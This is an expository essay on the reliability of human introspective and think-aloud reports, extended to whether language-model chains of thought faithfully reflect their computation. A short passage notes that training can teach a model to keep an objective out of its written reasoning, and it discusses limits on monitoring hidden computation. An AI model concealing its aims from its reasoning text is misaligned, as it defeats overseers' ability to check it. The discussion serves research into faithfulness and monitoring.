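Even if people who talk and people who don't all get 36 plus 59 right, the talkers may have switched from adding 60 and subtracting 1 to the method they learned at school, because it is easier to say aloud. Equal accuracy therefore doesn't show that talking left their thinking unchanged. Russo and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. An ideal test would compare both groups against a perfect record of the process, which nobody has.

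Some tasks, unlike mental arithmetic, leave a record of moves that is closer to the thinking itself. Newell and Simon compared seven people who thought aloud while searching for proofs in logic with 64 people who had done the same problems silently. The two groups tried essentially the same steps, including dead ends, about equally often. Ericsson found a similar match on the 8-puzzle, in which the player slides numbered tiles into order, except that the talkers made more moves on the first several puzzles, as if the silent group were planning further ahead. But the silent group had also entered its moves on a keyboard, and Ericsson and Simon admit that the experiment cannot show whether the talking or the keyboard made the difference.

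Equal scores also do not show that a report is complete, since someone could voice only a small part of their thinking and still solve every problem. Silence may even protect performance. Russo and colleagues suggest that people talk with whatever capacity the task leaves spare. When that runs out, they can take capacity from the task and perform worse, or stop talking and leave a gap in the report. If they mostly stop talking, their accuracy will not fall, but the transcript will have the least detail where the thinking was hardest. Durkin noticed in 1937 that people working on insight problems usually went quiet just before they found the solution.

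Thinking aloud can also impair performance in ways that scores on the main task do not capture. Hertzum and Holmegaard had 32 people play a code-breaking game while a second task interrupted them every 15 to 25 seconds, and those who thought aloud took longer to deal with the interruptions. A limit of 25 seconds per guess did not make thinking aloud more disruptive.

### Catching a thought at a random moment

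Waiting until the task is over avoids talking during it, but people forget a lot even in a short time. Russo and colleagues also had people solve problems silently and report their thoughts immediately afterwards. People who could see only their own answer made 25% fewer statements on addition problems, and 74% fewer on Raven's matrices, than people who had talked while solving them. Those who saw the addition problem again made 13.3 statements on average, compared with 10.1 for people who had talked while adding. The people who talked may have left out some steps, but Russo and colleagues suspect that those who saw the problem again were reconstructing the sum, which is easy with the numbers in front of them.

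People who wear Hurlburt's beepers also report afterwards, but on a single instant instead of a whole problem. In the version he calls *descriptive experience sampling*, the wearer hears about six beeps a day, takes notes at each one, and goes through them with an interviewer within about a day. The interviewer tries to separate what the wearer experienced from what the wearer assumes they must have experienced, and the pair repeat this over several days so that the wearer gets better at it.

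This arrangement makes sense on Ericsson and Simon's account, because the last thing a person attended to is still in short-term memory when the beep sounds. The person has not been talking, so talking cannot have altered it. The notes preserve a little of this, but the interview relies on long-term memory for the rest, and the interviewer's questions may shape what the person remembers. After several days of beeps, wearers may also start to watch their experience in anticipation of the next one.

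A more basic limit for the study of reasoning is that each beep samples a single moment, not a sequence. It might show that a woman was saying "carry the one" to herself at the moment of the beep. To work out how she got there, a researcher would need many beeps during many similar sums, and would still be piecing together a typical sum from fragments of different ones.

### Thousands of transcripts

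Thinking aloud captures sequences of thought, but analysing them by hand is slow, so classic studies often had only a handful of participants. Wurgaft, Zhang and colleagues (2025) automated the analysis in *Scaling up the think-aloud method*. They assigned 640 people to think aloud while playing the Game of 24, and 60 to play without that instruction. Players combine four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. Given 2, 3, 4 and 5, for instance, one can add 5 and 3, subtract 2 and multiply by 4. A speech-recognition program transcribed the recordings, and a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, turned each transcript into a map of the search, showing which numbers the player had left at each point and which operations they tried.

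After exclusions, Wurgaft and colleagues had 4,947 trials from 541 people, which they believed made theirs the largest think-aloud experiment ever run. Two of the researchers coded 50 trials by hand, which took each of them about eight and a quarter hours. At that rate, the full set would have taken 816 hours. Claude coded it in under two hours for $74. Claude's maps agreed with the human maps less than the two humans' maps agreed with each other, although the ranges overlapped.

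The talkers solved 49% of the problems and the control group 53%, a gap that narrowly missed statistical significance. They also took longer, averaging 125 seconds against 118. The four-point gap is close to the average that Fox and colleagues found, and both results are consistent with thinking aloud slightly lowering performance. Some of the gap may again come from the talkers' slowness, since players had only three minutes.

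Wurgaft and colleagues also checked whether the same problems were hard for both groups, which is a better guide to the process than total scores. If talking pushed people towards different methods, some problems should have become easier and others harder. There was no sign of this. Success rates on each problem correlated at .79 between talkers and controls, close to the .83 between two halves of the talkers. But the control group was small and saw only about 30 of the 200 problems, so this test is much weaker than the size of the whole study suggests.

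The transcripts also provide clues about why people failed. Players solved only 20% of the problems that required division, against 59% of the others, and 47% of the people who got those problems wrong never tried dividing. Wurgaft and colleagues conclude that many players did not consider it. That is plausible, but the maps contain only what people said, and someone who thinks of dividing 8 by 3 and immediately drops the idea may not mention it. Nearly a fifth of the original 6,400 recordings contained no relevant speech, even though the software prompted people to talk more whenever they fell too quiet.

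## Do people know what led them to an answer?

A think-aloud transcript may show that someone playing the Game of 24 never mentioned division, but it does not show why division failed to come to mind, and the player may not know either. Yet people seldom hesitate when asked why they did something. If the woman had turned 59 into 60 and her friend asked why, she would probably say that round numbers are easier to add. Both would take this as a report of something she had observed in herself.

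The psychologists Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people's explanations of what led them to an answer are more like guesses. A man who has just recalled his mother's maiden name can't say how he did it, except that it came to him, but he has plenty to say if someone asks why he took his job or why he likes a friend. Nisbett and Wilson doubted that he had observed his reasons for liking the friend any better than his retrieval of the name, and they wanted to know where the longer explanation came from.

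### Hints, pills and stockings

Some of their best evidence came from a 46-year-old experiment. In 1931 Norman Maier hung two cords from the ceiling of a laboratory strewn with poles, clamps, pliers and extension cords, and asked people to tie the ends together. The cords were too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other. People easily found some solutions, such as lengthening one cord with an extension cord, and each time Maier told them to do it a different way. The solution that interested him was to tie a weight to one cord, set it swinging like a pendulum, and catch it while holding the other. Most people could not find it on their own.

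When someone had been stuck for several minutes, Maier, who had been wandering around the room, casually set one of the cords swinging. The person typically built the pendulum within 45 seconds. Maier immediately asked how they had got the idea. One said, "It just dawned on me," and another said it was the only thing left to try. A psychology professor described picturing monkeys swinging from trees, an image that came with the complete solution.

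Slightly less than a third of the participants mentioned the swinging cord, and only after persistent questioning. Even they may have been guessing. Maier had found that another hint, twirling a weight on a cord, did not help people solve the problem. When he showed it to some participants before he set the cord swinging, all of them said that the twirling weight had helped them and denied that the swinging cord had played any part.

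Forgetting could explain why people left out the real hint, but not why they credited the useless one. The twirling weight may have helped people who then saw the cord swing, even though it was useless on its own. But they would still be wrong to deny that the swinging cord helped them. Hint tests on language models have much the same design.

Nisbett had also worked with Michael Storms on a study of people with insomnia. For two nights, the participants noted when they went to bed and when they fell asleep. For the next two, they took a placebo shortly before bed. Storms and Nisbett told some of them that it would cause a racing heart, irregular breathing and alertness, and others that it would calm them down. They expected the descriptions to have the opposite effect. People who lay awake with a racing heart would blame the pill instead of their worries, and so relax. People who were still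 tense after a calming pill would conclude that their worries must be especially bad.

People given the supposedly arousing pill reported falling asleep 28% quicker than before, and those given the supposedly calming pill reported taking 42% longer. When the researchers asked why, people who had slept better said that sleep came more easily later in the week, that an exam was over, or that trouble with a roommate or girlfriend was clearing up. People who had slept worse gave similar kinds of reasons. Almost all insisted that they had forgotten about the pill after taking it, and when they heard the researchers' theory, they did not recognise their own thinking in it.

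This case is weaker than Maier's. Participants reported their own sleep times, and when Kellogg and Baron repeated the experiment in 1975, they got the opposite result. Nisbett and Wilson argue that even if the theory about blaming the pill is wrong, something the experimenters manipulated made the difference, and participants never mentioned it. That answers a critic who thinks the pills worked in some other way. But if the pills had no effect, the participants who said the pills had nothing to do with their sleep were right.

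In the best known of their own small studies of ordinary judgments, Nisbett and Wilson posed as consumer researchers in a shop and asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason. When the interviewers asked about it directly, virtually everyone denied that it had affected their choice, and most seemed puzzled or worried by the question. Nisbett and Wilson found the effect by accident, while trying unsuccessfully to influence people's choices with smells. They guess that shoppers hold off on choosing the items they see first.

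In another study, 81 students memorised word pairs such as "ocean" and "moon" and later had to name a detergent. Learning the pairs raised the share of students who gave the answer that the pairs were meant to suggest, such as "Tide", from 10% to 20% on average. Nearly all the students could still recall nearly all the pairs, but they explained their answers by saying that Tide was the best-known brand, that their mothers used it, or that they liked the box.

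People also reported being influenced by things that had no effect on them. Ninety students watched a documentary, some of them while a power saw ran in the hall outside. The noise did not lower their ratings of the film, but 55% of those who heard it said it had.

Nisbett and Wilson admit that they picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong. They add that their own predictions were no more accurate than the participants' reports. Most of the factors they expected to influence people had no effect, and many they expected to be irrelevant mattered.

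### Where the answers come from

Nisbett and Wilson argue that people explain their actions by judging what would plausibly cause someone to act that way. Most of these judgments come from shared beliefs about causes. A man who says he enjoyed a party because he liked the people there may just have asked himself why people enjoy parties. They suggest he uses private knowledge only to check quickly that his worst enemies weren't there. Worry seems a likely reason for lying awake, and the weave of a stocking seems a likely reason for preferring it. A twirling weight resembles the pendulum that people went on to build, so it seems a likely source of the idea, while a slightly swaying cord doesn't.

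This explains how people can be sincere and wrong, but it also predicts that they will often be right. If a stranger walks up and hits someone, the victim will correctly say why he dislikes the stranger. People will also tend to be right when they have learned explicit rules for a judgment, as university admissions officers and car mechanics have. By this reasoning, the woman who learned to carry the one at school will usually be right when she says she carried the one, though she would also say so if she had done something else.

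If people work out their reasons from common knowledge, an outsider with the same knowledge should identify those reasons just as well. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this by having women read a long file on an applicant for a job at a crisis centre. The file varied in five ways, including whether the applicant was attractive, had an excellent academic record, or had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. The women rated how much they liked her and how sympathetic, intelligent and flexible she seemed, then rated how much each factor had influenced each of those ratings. Comparing ratings across versions of the file gave the actual effects. Another group, the observers, saw no file and guessed how such factors would influence their own judgments.

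| Judgment | Correlation of participants' reports with observers' guesses | Correlation of participants' reports with actual effects |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | .99 | .94 |
| Liking | .89 | –.31 |
| Sympathy | .84 | .14 |
| Flexibility | .77 | .11 |

Most people know that good grades make someone seem intelligent, and participants and observers both identified the influences on that judgment almost perfectly. For the other judgments, the participants' reports did not reliably show what had influenced them, and the observers did no better or worse. Nisbett and Wilson conclude that a report shows awareness of an influence only if it is more accurate than an outsider's guess. Philosophers call this advantage *privileged access*, knowledge of one's own states that an outside observer with the same public evidence would lack.

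### Fair and unfair questions

In a 1978 reply, Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller objected, among other things, to comparing what an individual says with an effect that exists only in a group. In the detergent study, about half of the students who said "Tide" after learning the word pairs would have said it anyway. A student who says "my mother uses it" may belong to that half. To find out, she would have to know what she would have said without the pairs. The experimenters estimated this for the group from students who had not seen the pairs, but neither they nor she could know it for her individually.

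Smith and Miller also objected that Nisbett and Wilson had never defined the processes that people supposedly can't report, and that several of the studies used the wrong statistical tests. When they reanalysed the job-applicant experiment, they found clear evidence that participants had some access to what had influenced them. The correlations in the table are fragile, since each is calculated from averages for only five factors. Smith and Miller thought researchers should ask under what conditions people have access to their mental processes, rather than whether they have it at all.

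The objection about groups is a good one, and Nisbett and Wilson had conceded part of it, allowing that participants may often have been right that something else mattered more. But a shopper who can't know whether position influenced her should say so, and virtually all of the shoppers said it hadn't.

In *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981), John Adair and Barry Spinner argued that agreement between participants and observers doesn't show that both groups got their answers in the same way. A participant might know that the grades impressed her, while an observer correctly guesses that they would. This is a fair reading of the intelligence ratings, but it doesn't explain the liking ratings, where participants agreed with the observers and both were wrong. Adair and Spinner also thought that participants may have given the answers they believed the experimenter wanted to hear.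 Nisbett and Wilson had acknowledged this possibility for studies like the one with the power saw, where the experimenter apologised for the noise before asking about it.

Ericsson and Simon, whose model of thinking aloud limits reports to what a person has attended to, objected that researchers were asking the wrong question at the wrong time. The insomniacs, for example, had to explain their sleep afterward, when they could recall little of what they had thought during the night. But timing can't be the whole explanation, because Maier questioned people as soon as they solved the problem, and most of Nisbett and Wilson's participants answered within seconds or minutes.

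The objection to the question is stronger, because "Why did you choose that one?" asks for a cause, and the cause may never have been among the person's thoughts. If the swinging cord made Maier's participants think of a pendulum directly, they had no intermediate thought to report. Both sides expect people to report the products of thinking better than the links between them, so they disagree less on this point than their reputations suggest.

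Nisbett and Wilson also said that their studies did not prove that people could never be accurate. They thought that proving this would require researchers to interrupt a process while it was happening, alert people to attend to it and coach them in observing it. They called such procedures theoretically interesting but "ecologically meaningless", since nothing like them happens in everyday life. In *Preliminary Comments Designed to Suspend The Introspection Controversy*, Hurlburt (1990) pointed out that his beeper studies did all three, and he saw no reason to call the method meaningless. However, he asks participants only what they were experiencing at the moment of the beep, not why. Their reports may well be accurate, but they don't test whether people know the causes of their choices.

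More recently, *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), an article in the journal *Philosophy*, argues that the sceptical reading of the stockings study contains two confusions. First, introspection is supposed to observe the process of deciding, but sceptics have looked at the psychological causes of that process. On this view, a shopper could accurately describe comparing the stockings and settling on one without knowing that the stockings' position had biased the comparison. Second, sceptics treat reasoning about a decision, or remembering it, as if it were introspection. A shopper who works out her reasons after choosing may reason badly, but that isn't evidence that she observed the choice badly.

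Both distinctions are worth making, but they defend introspection by narrowing what it is supposed to tell us. People who ask others for their reasons usually want to know what made the difference to their choice, and in the shop that was the position of the stockings.

### Giving reasons for a choice one didn't make

Neurologists have long known of patients who confidently explain behaviour whose cause they can't know. The most famous had undergone surgery that cut the connection between the two halves of the brain. In a case Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux described in 1978, the researchers showed a chicken claw to a patient's left hemisphere, which controls speech, and a snowy scene to his right. His left hand, which the right hemisphere controls, picked out a picture of a shovel. Asked why, he said you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. His left hemisphere had seen the claw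 and could see the shovel, but it hadn't seen the snow, so it explained the shovel by connecting it to the claw.

This is confabulation beyond reasonable doubt, but it is hard to generalise from a divided brain to an undivided one. *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) reports something similar in people with undivided brains. At Lund University, the researchers showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which of the two was more attractive. Sometimes the experimenter then handed the participant the chosen photograph and asked for reasons. On three of the trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph instead.

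Participants noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time. The figure rises to at most 26% if we include those who said afterwards that they had noticed something. People with unlimited time to choose noticed more swaps than those given two or five seconds. Participants were no more likely to notice a swap when the two faces looked less alike.

The participants who missed the swap explained choices they hadn't made. Someone who had picked a blonde woman might look at the photograph of a dark-haired one and say he chose her for her dark hair. Independent raters who didn't know which explanations followed a swap found those explanations just as emotional, detailed and confident as explanations of real choices. But some people kept part of their original reason without noticing that it no longer fitted. They said they had chosen a woman because she was smiling, though the woman in the photograph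 they were holding wasn't.

This design avoids the problem of judging individuals from group data, which Smith and Miller raised. The researchers know which face each person picked, so they don't have to estimate what would have happened without the manipulation. They can tell that a remark about the dark hair is false for that person on that trial.

Johansson told the British Psychological Society's research digest that interviews after the experiment had ruled out the possibility that people noticed the swaps but were too polite to say so. The effect also extends beyond photographs. His doctoral thesis, *Choice Blindness* (2006), reports that people choosing between consumer goods by taste and smell detected no more than a third of the swaps.

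*How something can be said about telling more than we can know* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2006) reports a closer search for signs that distinguish a false reason from a true one. Eighty new participants detected 27.5% of the swaps. The researchers transcribed 228 explanations of genuine choices and 163 of swapped ones, and compared them on more than 30 measures, including hedges, pauses, laughter, word length, verb tense and several signs that other researchers had linked to lying. In the longer explanations, people talking about their real choice used slightly more nouns and more positive adjectives. Neither difference appeared in the 2005 data, and neither would count as reliable after correcting for the number of comparisons. The same kind of analysis found more than twenty differences between men's and women's explanations, so it was sensitive enough to detect some differences.

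This shows that a listener can't tell invented explanations from explanations of genuine choices. The similar wording is weak evidence that people invent both kinds, since a true account and a false one can use the same words. James Moore and Patrick Haggard, commenting on the study, thought it implied that both might come from the same process, which is possible. But even an explanation made up on the spot has a good chance of being right when someone is holding the photograph they chose, because they can still see the features that attracted them.

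The experiment also partly tests memory. To notice the swap, participants only had to remember which face they had picked a few seconds earlier, but most did not notice it. They may have assumed that they had been given the face they reached for, since people nearly always get what they reach for. Vogel, Hall and colleagues (2024), in *The right face at the wrong place*, found that people also make the opposite mistake, confidently rejecting an outcome they had wanted because they had reached it through the wrong action. People seem to judge whether something is their choice partly by what they remember doing.

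Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues (*A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?*, 2013) repeated the photograph experiment, but for some choices an expert interviewer helped participants describe how they had chosen. With this help, participants detected 80% of the swaps. Petitmengin and colleagues agree with Nisbett and Wilson that people are usually unaware of their decision processes, but conclude that people can become aware of them with the right kind of attention.

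The large improvement shows that people had retained more about their choices than they reported when simply asked why, but it is less clear what they had retained. A person who has carefully described choosing a face will remember that face better, which is enough for them to notice the swap even if they don't know what made the face attractive to them. To test whether they know, researchers would have to influence the choice secretly, as Maier did with his cord, and see whether guided participants identify the influence.

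### Contents and causes

Nisbett and Wilson grant that people have private knowledge of what they are attending to and what sensations they have, and that people know their own emotions and plans better than an observer does. They also accept that Maier's psychology professor pictured monkeys, and that the image may have helped. They deny only that the image was the process that solved the problem.

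Critics have complained ever since that nobody has clearly separated mental content from mental process. An example from Nisbett and Wilson shows why this is hard. An acquaintance said he knew exactly how he had recalled his mother's maiden name, because he had first thought of his uncle's surname, which was the same. Nisbett and Wilson reply that this doesn't explain how he recalled his uncle's name. They are right, but if his account is true, it still explains part of how he reached the answer. In 2002 Wilson conceded that the 1977 claims had gone too far.

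People therefore report what came to mind more reliably than why it came to mind. Even reports of what came to mind depend on people being asked soon afterward, as the swapped photographs show. The woman can probably tell her friend that she thought of 60, then 96, then 95, which her friend could not have known without asking. When she adds that she thought of 60 because round numbers are easier, she is very likely right, but her friend could have come up with that reason herself.

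## Is a model's chain of thought like a person describing a thought in progress?

Programmers often make a program print messages as it runs so they can see what it is doing. For example, a program that adds numbers column by column might print "carrying the one" whenever a column comes to ten or more. These messages describe the addition as it happens, and they have some of the same problems as a person's reports when thinking aloud.

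Printing takes time, which doesn't change the result of a sum. But many programs have parts that run at the same time, and a fault may appear only when one part finishes before another. A print statement can delay one part just enough to prevent the fault, which returns when the programmer deletes the statement. Programmers call this the *probe effect*. It is a form of reactivity, although timing causes it rather than divided attention.

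A program's message also contains only what the programmer put there. If she replaces the column method with a table of stored answers but leaves the message in place, the program may print "carrying the one" even though it no longer carries anything. But she can also make it print the current value of a variable, such as the carried digit. That message depends on the program's state, which is as close as an ordinary program comes to introspection.

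An ordinary program doesn't read its own log messages, so apart from timing it would run the same way without them. But a language model uses every token it writes as input for the ones that follow. In *State over Tokens*, Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025) therefore distinguish a log, which records what a process has done, from a *state*, which holds what the process needs to continue, and they think a chain of thought is a state.

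### Reasoning before the answer and explaining after it

Suppose a user asks a model for 27 × 14 and wants only the number. The model writes 378. When the user asks how it got there, it writes "270 + 108 = 378", having split 14 into 10 and 4. Another user asks for the working first, and the model writes the same line before giving its answer. If each number is a single token, the model in the second conversation can use the written 270 and 108 to produce 378, while in the first it produced 378 before either number was in the text.

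| Order | Numbers in the input when the model first writes 378 | Numbers in the input when it writes 270 |
|---|---|---|
| Answer, then explanation | 27, 14 | 27, 14, 378 |
| Working, then answer | 27, 14, 270, 108 | 27, 14 |

When the model writes the answer first, the 270 and 108 it writes afterward cannot have contributed to it. The model may have computed something like them inside the forward pass, but the explanation is a new computation, and its input already includes 378. Many other explanations would fit that number equally well, such as multiplying 27 by 7 to get 189 and then doubling it. If someone changed the 378 to 368 before asking for the explanation, the model would have to account for an answer it never gave, like the people who explained why they had chosen a photograph they had not chosen.

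The model does have something resembling a memory of the original computation. While it writes the explanation, it can draw on its activations from earlier positions, including those that led to 378. Levy and colleagues point out that the model could recompute all of these activations from the text and get exactly the same values. So unlike a person's memory of a sum, they don't fade. But the model may not be able to describe them, and Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of adding 36 and 59 left out part of what the researchers found.

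When the working comes first, the pass that writes 378 already has 270 and 108 in the text and only needs to add them. But 27 × 14 is easy enough that the model might get the answer without using them. Researchers can test this by changing a written step and seeing whether the answer changes.

The survey *Implicit Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) compares reasoning without written steps to silent thinking, and written reasoning to people explaining their thoughts aloud. This blurs a distinction that was important to Ericsson and Simon, who expected people's thinking to change when they explained it, but not when they only voiced it. A chain of thought written before the answer is more like doing a sum on paper than explaining or voicing a thought, because people doing a sum go on to use what they have written.

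### Where the human comparison holds, and where it fails

Some of the difficulties people have in reporting their thoughts also apply to models. Writing changes the computation, because once a model has written 270, that number is part of the input to its next pass. When describing a thought changes a person's thinking, researchers usually regard the change as an unwanted side effect, but developers have models write out their reasoning because it improves the answers.

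Putting the computation into words also loses detail, because the text records only the token that the program picked at each position, not how the alternatives scored. A reader who sees 270 can't tell whether 280 scored almost as high. And an account the model gives afterwards can be invented, as a person's can.

Comte's objection to observing one's own reasoning doesn't apply to researchers studying a model, because they don't use the model's own capacity to observe it. They can copy its activations while it runs. Copying takes time, but no part of a forward pass depends on how long another part took, so the copying doesn't change or interrupt the computation, unlike introspection, which James compared to seizing a spinning top to catch its motion.

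Researchers can also repeat a run exactly by using the same input, random choices, hardware and software. On different hardware, tiny rounding differences can change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks. Researchers can also change one written step, leave everything before it alone, and let the model continue. Johansson and Hall could swap the photograph that a person had chosen, but nobody can swap a single step in the middle of a person's reasoning.

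Only people with the model's parameters have these advantages, and even they have to work out what the recorded numbers mean. Someone using a commercial chatbot usually can't see the activations or the raw chain of thought, so they are in about the same position as a friend listening to the woman explain her sum.

Barez and colleagues respond to the charge that they hold models to an unfair standard compared with people. They argue that people in critical jobs can be cross-examined with documents and other evidence, whereas users often take chains of thought at face value. Training can also teach a model to keep an objective out of its text, and people don't normally go through anything equivalent. Law and morality limit how far anyone may look inside another person's head, but researchers may inspect a model's activations. These differences are reasons to check chains of thought, though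 being able to check them doesn't make them more likely to be accurate.

### Parallel computation and sequential text

Barez and colleagues also give a structural reason to expect a chain of thought to be inaccurate. When asked for 24 ÷ 3, a model may write that it will see how many times 3 goes into 24. Inside the model, several *attention heads*, components that gather information from earlier tokens, may simultaneously recall the answer as a memorised fact, find 24 in the eight times table, and calculate the division. The text presents one thing after another, so it can describe at most one of these routes. They add that different pieces of information overlap in the same activations, which makes it even harder to separate and list the routes.

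This is a good argument against treating a chain as a complete account of a forward pass. It doesn't show that the stated steps played no part in the answer, and by Barez and colleagues' own definition, a faithful description can leave out nearly everything except the causes that mattered. Human brains also do many things in parallel, and people can still report correctly that they got to 15 before 95. Barez and colleagues acknowledge that much of the direct evidence comes from small models such as Llama-2 7B, although they expect the mismatch to persist in larger ones.

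The argument is also much stronger for short problems than for long ones. When each step needs the result of the previous one, a model can't do all the steps at once. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of multi-step reasoning in models, describes a small transformer that Brinkmann and colleagues trained to find paths through tree diagrams. The transformer worked backwards from the goal and climbed one level of the tree per layer, so its number of layers limited how far it could climb.

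*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) proposes a measure of this limit. A model's *opaque serial depth* is the length of the longest computation it can do without passing through something a person could read, such as a written token. In a standard transformer, this depth is proportional to the number of layers. Using activations from earlier positions doesn't increase it, because each layer can use only what the layer below produced at those positions. A written token is fed back in at the first layer, so the model can continue a longer chain of dependent steps only by putting some of it into the text.

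Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated upper limits on this depth for Google's Gemma 3 models and published a tool that does the same for other neural networks. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) refines the measure by specifying which points in a computation count as rooted in natural language, which can include text from models trained with reinforcement learning. But the measure can't show that the words mean to the model what they mean to a reader. It gives an upper limit on how much step-by-step work a model can do out of sight, and the model may still do a lot within that limit.

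### The chain as working memory

*Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models* (2022) likened a chain of thought to the notebook people use to work out mathematical problems without holding everything in short-term memory. It also reported that ChatGPT models solved most of a set of trick questions even when told to give the shortest possible answer, so they didn't always need to write out their reasoning.

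Levy and colleagues think a model depends on its written text more than the analogy of a person with a notebook suggests. They imagine a person in a room with a problem on a whiteboard. Every ten seconds, the person's memory resets to what it was on entering the room, and in each interval the person can read the board and add one word. The person would write down intermediate results, probably omit the mental calculations in between, and might use abbreviations that a visitor would misread. Someone with a notebook also has a memory, but a model starts every pass with only the text, since even its stored activations are determined by that text.

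There is some direct evidence that models use their text this way. Pan and colleagues describe "iteration heads", attention heads that Cabannes and colleagues found in models writing chains of thought. These heads pick up interim results from the model's earlier tokens. In a counting task, for example, one attends to "Step 4" as the model writes "Step 5".

On this view, the chain should not be judged as testimony. Levy and colleagues give the example of the Catalan numbers, a sequence that begins 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42, in which each number comes from multiplying and adding the earlier ones. A program needs the 1, 1, 2, 5 and 14 to compute the 42, but that list does not explain how the program works. A program could also add 10 to each number before storing it and subtract 10 before using it. The stored numbers would then be 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52, and a reader who took them literally would be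 wrong about every one.

The list doesn't explain the method, but it does show that the program reached 14 before 42, and people's accounts of their own thinking often get such steps right too. The coded version shows only that a model could use words in a private sense. Models learn from human text in which 270 means 270, and the simplest explanation of why writing 270 helps a model is that it uses the number the same way. So a chain that serves as working memory may be better evidence of intermediate results than of reasons. If a model writes that it chose a method because it was simpler, its later calculations don't depend on whether that is true.

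Mouseli and Moayedi (2026), in *Computation, Not Memory*, tested how much a model relies on its written reasoning. They asked two small models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, to move files into an archive without touching any that were locked. Occasionally, a message reported that a particular file's lock had changed but not whether the file was now locked, so the model had to work that out from the history, which always stayed in its input. Mouseli and Moayedi varied whether the model could reason before each command and whether its earlier reasoning stayed in the input.

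Without reasoning, 22.8% of Qwen3-8B's attempts to move or delete a file were aimed at a locked one. With reasoning, 1.4% to 2.3% were. Deleting the earlier reasoning before each new turn changed the rate by only 0.5 percentage points. Keeping it helped more in episodes twice as long, where it cut the rate from 4.6% to 1.7%.

Notes can also go out of date. In 75 cases, a note correctly recorded a file as unlocked, and then a message announced that its lock had changed. With the notes but no fresh reasoning, Qwen3-8B moved the file anyway in 31 cases. With fresh reasoning, it still did so in 21.

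The experiment in *Computation, Not Memory* mostly separates two uses of text, although the title sounds like a refutation of the working-memory view. Notes left over from earlier turns mattered little, but fresh reasoning did matter, and Levy and colleagues' claim that the tokens carry the state is about tokens within a chain of fresh reasoning. The content of the reasoning mattered too. A row of dots as long as the model's own reasoning didn't reproduce the benefit, and when Mouseli and Moayedi substituted reasoning written for a slightly different history, the model acted on the substitute.

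However, Barez and colleagues cite work by Pfau and colleagues in which meaningless filler tokens, such as dots, let models solve problems they had previously failed, especially after training designed for this purpose. Extra tokens give a model more room to compute even if the text is meaningless, so better performance with a chain of thought isn't enough to show that the model used the words.

### Tasks on which thinking in words does harm

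If writing is part of the computation, it should also be able to make the answer worse. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) looked for such cases in *Mind Your Step (by Step)*. They adapted six tasks from psychology on which talking or deliberating makes people do worse, and compared models' direct answers with their answers after a chain of thought.

Chain of thought also lowered the models' performance on three of the tasks. In the first, the model saw 15 strings of letters generated by a made-up grammar and judged whether a new string followed the same rules. People can learn such grammars without being able to state them, and do worse when asked to put the rules into words. The second was a version of the verbal overshadowing experiment, in which the model had to pick out a face it had already seen from five candidates. In the third, the model learned labels for ten vehicles over repeated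 rounds of feedback. One feature predicted the label for eight of the ten, but only the licence plate identified every vehicle. People asked to explain the labels tend to look for a general rule and learn more slowly.

| Task (direct answer → chain of thought) | GPT-4o | Claude 3 Opus | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar, accuracy (chance is 50%) | 87.5% → 64.4% | 70.7% → 62.7% | 65.9% → 67.7% |
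| Faces, accuracy (chance is 20%) | 64.0% → 51.2% | 44.0% → 29.6% | 97.8% → 94.8% |
| Vehicles, average rounds needed | 2.9 → 12.5 | 2.4 → 5.5 | 2.3 → 6.4 |

The most quoted figure is a 36.3-point drop on the grammar task, from 94.0% for GPT-4o answering directly to 57.7% for o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model. It compares two models because o1-preview's reasoning couldn't be switched off, so the 23-point drop within GPT-4o is better evidence.

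The vehicle task shows most clearly what went wrong. When GPT-4o answered directly, it got all ten labels right by the second or third round. With a chain of thought, it still averaged eight out of ten after fifteen rounds, the score it would get by following the general rule. Explicitly telling the model to match licence plates removed the harm, so the problem was the kind of reasoning it wrote by default.

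The other three tasks gave mixed results. When models judged whether two statements contradict each other, a chain of thought raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 53.2% to 93.9% on one set of questions and lowered Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 73.2% to 68.2%. It made no reliable difference on a problem about tilting glasses of water, which people solve better by imagining the movement. It mostly helped models choose the best of four apartments from a long list of features. People in the original study saw each of 48 statements for four seconds and had to remember them, whereas the models had the whole list in their input.

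Liu and colleagues claim only that human failures are a good guide to where chains of thought will fail, not that models and people think alike. They compared their 50 results with random samples from 378 earlier comparisons of direct and step-by-step answers, and none of 100,000 samples showed as large an average drop. This supports their claim, but the causes of failure may still differ between people and models. The face test made verbal descriptions less useful, because all the candidates matched on seven describable features such as hair colour and age group. The model also had the original picture in its input throughout, so it can't have forgotten the face, as a person might.

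These drops are evidence that the written steps affect the answers, since accuracy would otherwise have stayed the same. They also suggest that a direct answer can use patterns that the model fails to put into words. *The Curse of CoT* (2025) reached a similar conclusion about tasks in which models infer a pattern from examples. Chains of thought did consistently worse than direct answers on these tasks, and when they led to correct answers, it was often because the model had recognised the pattern without stating it correctly.

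Newer models show the same unevenness. In *SyntaxBench* (2026), a test of operations on strings of letters, Qwen3.6-27B did better with its thinking mode off when given one worked example, while Gemma4-31B scored almost the same either way on tasks it already did nearly perfectly. *BrainBench* (2026), which tests common sense, found that extended thinking helped models work out what a speaker really meant, but gave them a chance to abandon a correct first answer on some questions about everyday physics.

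According to the survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), accuracy typically rises as chains get longer, then peaks and falls. Part of the fall could occur because hard questions produce both long chains and wrong answers. But *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) found that limiting thinking tokens reduced the fall on questions about what other people believe, which suggests that length itself causes some of it.

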